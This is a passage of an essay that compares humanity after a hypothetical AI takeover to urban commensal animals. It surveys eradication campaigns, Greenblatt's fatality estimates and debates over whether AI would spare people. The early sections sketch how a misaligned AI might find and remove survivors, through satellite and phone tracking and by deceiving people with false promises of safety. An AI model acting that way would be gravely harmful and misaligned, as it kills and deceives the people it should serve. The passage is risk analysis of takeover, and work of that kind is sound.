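Humans also breed slowly, so a host that failed to remove them all would have plenty of time to try again. The poison drop on Henderson Island killed more than 99.8 per cent of the rats, but the population recovered within a few years. If an attack killed the same share of humanity, 16 million people would survive. Growing at 3 per cent a year, they would need about 210 years to get back to eight billion.

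A host would find the second condition harder to meet in one region than across the whole Earth. People could move back into a cleared region, as foxes move into empty territories, but only if others survived elsewhere. The few astronauts in orbit depend on supplies from the ground, and no other planet has a population that could recolonise the Earth.

Humans are also easy to find. An adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, and most people need fires, buildings and fields. The Lykov family had lived in a remote part of Siberia for about 40 years without outside contact when, in 1978, geologists flying over the area noticed their garden on a mountainside.

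The successful campaign against coypus in eastern England took about one year of work for every 100 km². At that rate, covering all the land outside Antarctica would take about 1.35 million years of work, or seven weeks for ten million robots. This is only a rough guide to scale. Humans could fight back and shelter in bunkers, but they would be easier to find than coypus because they weigh ten times as much and AI could use satellites, which the trappers didn't have.

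However, humans have abilities that no other target of eradication has had. They can recognise an attack, whereas a rat cannot know why grain has been left out as bait. They can warn others within minutes and store food before an attack starts. They can separate into small groups, hide in mines or forests, and sabotage the machines that hunt them. They can also help strangers survive, while rats compete for whatever bait is left.

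Some of these advantages conflict. People who hide underground eventually run out of stored food, and those who come up to grow more are visible. Cooperation requires communication, which a host could intercept. People also seek each other out, so one person with a tracked phone could lead machines to a whole group, as a radio-collared Judas goat leads hunters to a herd. Groups that avoid all contact may be too small to survive a few accidents or a run of childless couples. An AI could also deceive people in ways that no trapper can deceive a rat, perhaps by promising safety to those who come out of hiding.

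Nobody has tried to eradicate a whole species that could understand the plan, so the record of animal eradications cannot settle whether AI could remove humans. Human intelligence would probably slow eradication and leave more survivors after the first attack. It would give much less protection against a more intelligent host that controlled industry and could keep searching for survivors for decades.

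If AI systems still relied on people to run mines and power stations, killing everyone would also stop the machines. By the time robots could do that work, they could probably also search for survivors. People could therefore be impossible to remove at first but not later, and their long-term survival would depend on AI systems having too little reason to remove them all.

### How many people might die

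Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to prevent harm from misaligned AI. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that if misaligned AI systems take over, there is about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within 300 years. Averaged over all the outcomes he considers, the takeover would kill about half of the people now alive.

He divides the danger into three causes.

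| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| AI systems that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts and efforts to keep power | 5% | About 25% of people on average |

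The figures for the takeover assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. This adds about 26 percentage points, bringing the expected deaths to about half of all people.

Greenblatt agrees with Christiano that AI systems would give up very little by sparing people. He expects that doing so would delay industrial expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping only digital copies of people might take a trillionth.

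But he writes that even though killing people gains so little, everyone would die if AI systems held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. He puts the chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, which accounts for most of the survivors in his estimate. The remaining 15 per cent matches his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion causes extinction.

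An AI might spare humans because of its own preferences, or because others wanted humans to live. It might keep people alive in case it later met aliens who would reward it for doing so. It might also act on behalf of distant civilisations it could never contact, if it reasoned that they would do something it valued in return.

A small motive to keep people alive would not always be enough. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay, and AI systems racing one another might be unable to. An AI could also have a slight wish to keep people alive and never act on it, just as large organisations seldom act on their smallest priorities. Greenblatt initially puts the chance of such failures at 20 per cent, then lowers it to about 15 per cent because some AI systems might care much more. Multiplying the 85 per cent chance that such a motive exists by the 85 per cent chance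 that it is sufficient gives about a 72 per cent chance of both.

Rats, by contrast, survive in New York even though hardly anyone wants them there and the city spends money on killing them. If rats needed people to have even a small motive to spare them, they would have disappeared from most cities long ago. Greenblatt allows that AI systems might not want to expand quickly, which would leave more room for people to survive unnoticed, but he thinks this makes little difference because the systems' other activities could still kill people.

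His result also depends heavily on the chance that AI systems would care about people even a little. A reader who commented on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepted the basic argument but could not put that chance above 10 to 15 per cent. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 per cent with 12 lowers the chance that AI systems have sufficient motive to spare people from 72 per cent to about 10. The history of rats and sparrows doesn't help to choose between the two figures, since both are guesses about what AI systems would value. Greenblatt himself calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

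### Whether a little care would be enough

Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not spare humans merely because doing so would take few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he calculates that the Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he gives as $170 billion, would be $77.18. Yudkowsky expects an AI to be no more willing to give up that sunlight than Arnault is to give $77.18 to everyone who would like it.

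The comparison shows that someone does not want to give something away just because they would hardly miss it. It is weaker against Christiano and Greenblatt, who do not claim otherwise. They argue that an AI might have a slight wish to keep people alive, and that this could be enough because doing so would take so little of what the AI has. Billionaires refuse most requests, but many still give far more than $77 to causes they like.

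Soares and Yudkowsky also argue, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on their book's website, that an AI's care would help people only if it were of exactly the right kind, which training is unlikely to produce. People who love nature might still remove parasites that eat other animals alive, if they had the power. An AI that liked humans might similarly edit them to suit its other preferences.

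Even the goal of "free people getting what they want" could go wrong, depending on what the AI counted as a person or a want. It might grant every request, including one to end humanity. Or it might count all animals almost equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. They do not expect an AI to have even this goal. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* says AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone.

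Their objection is a stronger argument against expecting a good future than against expecting bare survival. Some of the outcomes they describe would be bad but would leave people alive, such as a small habitable world in which an AI satisfied people's spiteful wishes along with their kinder ones. An AI could leave people some land and sunlight without understanding human happiness. It would need only a stable preference for humans in particular to continue existing, which is still a demanding condition, but much less demanding than understanding what makes them happy.

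Slight care could still be more dangerous than indifference in one respect, because an AI that wanted humans to exist in some improved form would have a reason to interfere with them even if they were doing no harm. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI has changed them into someone radically different without their informed consent. Sewer rats do not face this danger, because nobody cares enough about them to want to improve them.

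## What kind of life a human commensal would have

A commensal population can succeed in four ways. It can be large, which is what people usually mean when they say that pigeons or rats thrive in cities. It can be secure, meaning that it is likely to survive a disease, a bad winter or a change in its host's habits. Its members can have good lives, which depends on how long they live, how healthy they are and whether they enjoy their lives. They can also have some control over their future. Most people would want all four from life around an AI host, but city animals often have one without the others.

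### The foxes of Bristol

Baker, Funk and colleagues (2004) report in *The impact of human attitudes on the social and spatial organization* that about one in ten households in north-west Bristol put out food for foxes in the early 1990s. The average fox group grew from 2.25 adults in 1990 to 6.57 in 1994. Only about 10 per cent of adults died each year, most often on the roads.

In spring 1994 the foxes began to catch mange, a skin disease caused by burrowing mites. Adult deaths rose to about 35 per cent a season, or 82 per cent a year (1 − 0.65⁴ ≈ 0.82). Within two years every fox in the study groups was dead, and in 1999 the density of foxes in the area was still less than a tenth of what it had been.

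The foxes did not die for lack of food. During the outbreak, households in one group's territory put out an average of 78 megajoules of food a week, nearly three times what a breeding pair needs. Most people who stopped feeding the foxes did so because they no longer saw any or because the food lay uneaten. By 1999, fewer than 1 per cent of households were feeding them. Baker and colleagues thought that people were unlikely to start again until they saw foxes regularly, and that fear of mange might put some off even then. People had fed the foxes because they enjoyed watching them, so the foxes lost this food when they became rare.

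### How long city animals live

Most foxes die young even without an epidemic. The Natural History Museum says they live one to three years on average, although some reach nine. *Demography of a carnivore, the red fox, Vulpes vulpes*, by Devenish-Nelson, Harris and colleagues, compares survival in two urban and six rural populations, based mostly on the ages of dead foxes.

| Year of life | Survival in Bristol | Survival in London | Survival in six rural populations |
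|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48% | 42% | 30–43% |
| Second | 54% | 43% | 35–88% |
| Third | 53% | 47% | 50–95% |

At the Bristol rates, about 14 of every 100 cubs would live to age three. Young foxes did fairly well in the two cities, but older ones had no clear advantage over rural foxes. The comparison is rough, because people hunted foxes in London and in most of the rural areas, and most of the data are from the 1960s to the 1980s.

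These figures imply that nearly half of Bristol's adult foxes died each year between 1977 and 1985, compared with the 10 per cent that Baker and colleagues found in the early 1990s. The earlier estimate comes from a large sample of mostly road-killed foxes and depends on the population having been stable. The later one comes from a few groups in the kind of housing that suits foxes best, so it may reflect only a few favourable years in a favourable area.

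Street pigeons also die young. Lipka (2022), in *Feral Pigeon Fact Sheet*, gives their average lifespan in cities as two to three years and the maximum as 14. Giunchi, Albores-Barajas and colleagues (2023), in *Feral Pigeons*, cite a formula by which a bird of this size should be able to live to about 15. A few pigeons evidently live almost that long, so the low average reflects early deaths rather than fast ageing.

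Adult pigeons can do much better with regular food and shelter. Récapet, Dauphin and colleagues tracked birds at two pigeon houses near Paris, in Pantin and Fontenay, where staff put out 50 kg of seed a week (*Eumelanin-based colouration reflects local survival of juvenile feral pigeons*, 2013). In an average month, 99.0 per cent of the adults at Pantin and 98.4 per cent at Fontenay survived and stayed, which comes to about 89 and 82 per cent over a year. If those rates held throughout life, an adult could expect to live roughly another five to eight years. The average for street pigeons is lower, perhaps partly because it includes birds that die in their first months.

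Staff at the pigeon houses also controlled how many chicks hatched. In 2007 they took every newly laid egg they found at Pantin, and only one chick hatched there. At Fontenay they took none that year or the next, and about 100 chicks hatched each year. In 2009 they took one egg from each clutch at Fontenay, and 34 chicks hatched. These chicks were more likely to survive and stay than those hatched there in the previous two years. However, some of the missing young birds may have moved elsewhere rather than died, and the comparison covers only three years.

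The pigeons came to these houses freely and lived long for their species, but people decided how many young they raised. An AI host that liked having humans around might manage them in much the same way. Humans could then be healthy and secure for as long as the arrangement lasted, but not free to have children.

### Injuries and illness

Some dangers in a city are side effects of things people wanted for other reasons. *Phantom of the forest or successful citizen*, a study of goshawks, attributes a third of the recorded deaths of urban birds to collisions with glass, and they were about three times as likely as rural ones to die this way. Many pigeons in Paris have lost toes. In *Urban pigeons losing toes due to human activities*, Jiguet, Sunnen and colleagues (2019) found that this was more common in blocks with more air and noise pollution. It also tended to be more common where there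 were more hairdressers, perhaps because cut hair winds around the birds' toes and cuts off the blood. The pigeon findings are only correlations, and the one with hairdressers is weak.

Cities can also protect animals from rural dangers. Gosselink and Van Deelen (2007), in *Survival and Cause-Specific Mortality of Red Foxes in Agricultural and Urban Areas*, followed 335 foxes in Illinois. Coyotes caused 40 per cent of deaths among rural foxes and mange caused 2 per cent, but among urban foxes mange caused 45 per cent. Of the young urban foxes, 83 per cent survived in summers without mange and 10 per cent survived when it was present.

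Disease varies in the same way. Werner and Nunn (2020), in *Effect of urban habitat use on parasitism in mammals*, combined 46 studies of 33 species. Parasites with complex life cycles, which usually need more than one kind of host, were less common in urban carnivores and primates than in their non-urban relatives, possibly because cities lack some of the other hosts. But Murray (2019), in *City sicker*, found that urban wildlife was less healthy overall, because it carried more toxic substances and more parasites that spread by close contact.

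Other reviews found smaller effects or none. In *The impact of urbanization on health depends on the health metric* (2024), Reid, Capilla-Lasheras and colleagues found no clear difference in health between urban and non-urban birds of 51 species, though health got slightly worse as places became more built up. In *Stress in the city* (2020), Iglesias-Carrasco, Aich and colleagues found no difference in stress hormones between urban and non-urban vertebrates, but warned that better methods might still reveal one.

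The results are mixed partly because cities differ. In a Hungarian study of great tits, *Site‐Specific Impacts of Urbanisation on Annual Survival of a Forest Bird*, about 57 per cent of adults survived each year in one town and 40 per cent in another, with survival at both forest sites in between. So there is no general answer to whether a wild animal is better off in a city, and none of these measures shows whether it enjoys its life.

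Humans around an AI host would probably also find some places much better than others. They would understand the dangers better than foxes do, and could warn their children about them. But they would understand how precarious their position was and, unlike foxes, might worry that their street would be demolished the next year.

### Residents without a vote

Moral arguments about animals usually concern either pets and livestock or animals in the wilderness. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and the political philosopher Will Kymlicka add a third group, "liminal animals" such as foxes, pigeons and sparrows, which live among people without belonging to anyone. They propose that domesticated animals should be citizens of human societies and that animals in the wilderness should count as sovereign communities, rather like foreign nations. Liminal animals would be "denizens", residents with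 a right to stay but without full membership.

Most of these animals have nowhere else to live, so people would not be entitled to kill or expel them just for being in a city. People would also have to consider them when building, for example by using glass that birds can see. But people would owe denizens less than they owe citizens. They would not have to give foxes medical care or protect pigeons from hawks, and they could limit the animals' numbers by securing food waste, blocking nest sites or using contraception.

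The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane objected in *Cosmozoopolis* (2013) that an animal's rights should depend on its interests rather than on which group it belongs to. A fox with a broken leg suffers as much as a dog with one, yet under Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory only the dog would have a right to treatment. They reply that citizenship also brings duties. To turn foxes into citizens, people would have to confine them and train them to follow social rules, and most foxes are better off keeping their distance. This is a good reason not to impose a citizen's duties on foxes, but a weaker reason to leave an injured one untreated.

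Humans would be far better off as denizens than in the position of rats. AI systems could not clear people off land just because the land was useful, and would have to keep pollution and heat within limits that people could survive. People would have no vote on anything else. But the argument for denying foxes the vote would not apply to people, who can already follow rules, argue and vote without anyone confining or training them.

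A right of residence also has to be enforced to protect anyone. In August 1972, Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, gave most of the country's Asian residents 90 days to leave. Many had been born there. Britain took in more than 27,000 of them, and other countries took most of the rest. If AI systems stopped tolerating people, there would be no other country to go to, no court outside the AI systems' control, and no outside government to object.

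### Whether powerlessness would matter

Some people doubt that losing power would change ordinary lives much. A typical worker can't influence the economy and can suddenly lose their job in a recession. Their vote almost never decides an election, and new technology arrives whether or not they want it. Yet most people are reasonably happy, because they care more about their families, friends and hobbies than about influencing the world. If AI systems replaced the bankers, officials and engineers who make decisions now, daily life might feel much the same, or even be much better if people got a share of what the machines produced. Many descendants of aristocrats, for example, have lost their families' political power but have antibiotics and central heating, which their ancestors lacked.

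This argument is right that one person can live well with very little power, but it wrongly extends that to everyone. A government can ignore any one voter, and a company any one customer, but neither can ignore all of them. Someone who never votes or protests still benefits, because rulers who want the support of similar people have to treat that person tolerably too. Kulveit and colleagues' warning about gradual disempowerment rests on the same dependence of institutions on people. After an AI takeover, everyone's combined power would be nearly zero, as each person's is now.

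Powerless people today also live under rulers who have the same bodily needs. A minister who lets the air become poisonous has to breathe it too, or at least has children who do. AI systems would not share that interest in breathable air.

People without formal power have also won it. British women could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918, and only men could change the law. Women campaigned and broke windows, and during the First World War they did work the country needed. Many of the men in Parliament also had wives and daughters who wanted the vote. People under AI systems could still campaign, but their hosts would not need their work and would have no family ties to them.

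The hopeful argument also assumes that people would receive rent from property or some kind of welfare payment. A host that paid either would be respecting people's claims or looking after them, and we do neither for rats. The argument therefore applies to humans whom AI systems had chosen to spare, and gives little reason for hope if they had merely overlooked us.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* agrees that people would probably survive and live well, but considers the loss enormous. Farmers make animals suffer because it is a cheap way to get meat, but advanced AI systems would have no use for people and so no similar reason to make them suffer. The essay's argument, like Christiano's and Greenblatt's, depends on the systems caring at least slightly about humanity. But the systems would keep almost all of the galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could reach, which the essay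 puts at about four billion. With only a tiny share of that matter, people could never develop into minds as powerful as the leading AI systems, and in the very distant future their civilisation would run out of resources sooner.

How bad this is depends on whose lives count. A galaxy like ours has at least 100 billion stars, or about 12 for each person now alive, which is plenty if only existing people matter. But it is one galaxy in four billion, which is almost nothing if all the people who could have lived elsewhere matter too. The essay counts those possible people, and suggests that waiting even 1,000 years to build such AI would be worthwhile if humanity then kept much more than one galaxy.

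People could be rich and still have no control over their future, for example if AI systems gave humanity half the galaxies but made every important decision in them. Humanity has so far lived on one planet, and few people feel deprived because they lack other galaxies. Missing out on resources is therefore a weaker reason to fear powerlessness than having no way to respond if their treatment got worse.

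A reader who commented on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* thought the comfortable outcome was fragile. The reader argued that if AI systems valued people slightly less, they would use the resources for something else and people would die out, and that if they valued people slightly more, they would give them real power. The second claim seems wrong, since many owners love their dogs and spend thousands of dollars on them without letting them run the household. The first is harder to dismiss, because a small change in AI systems' values could be fatal to people, who would have nothing to bargain with.
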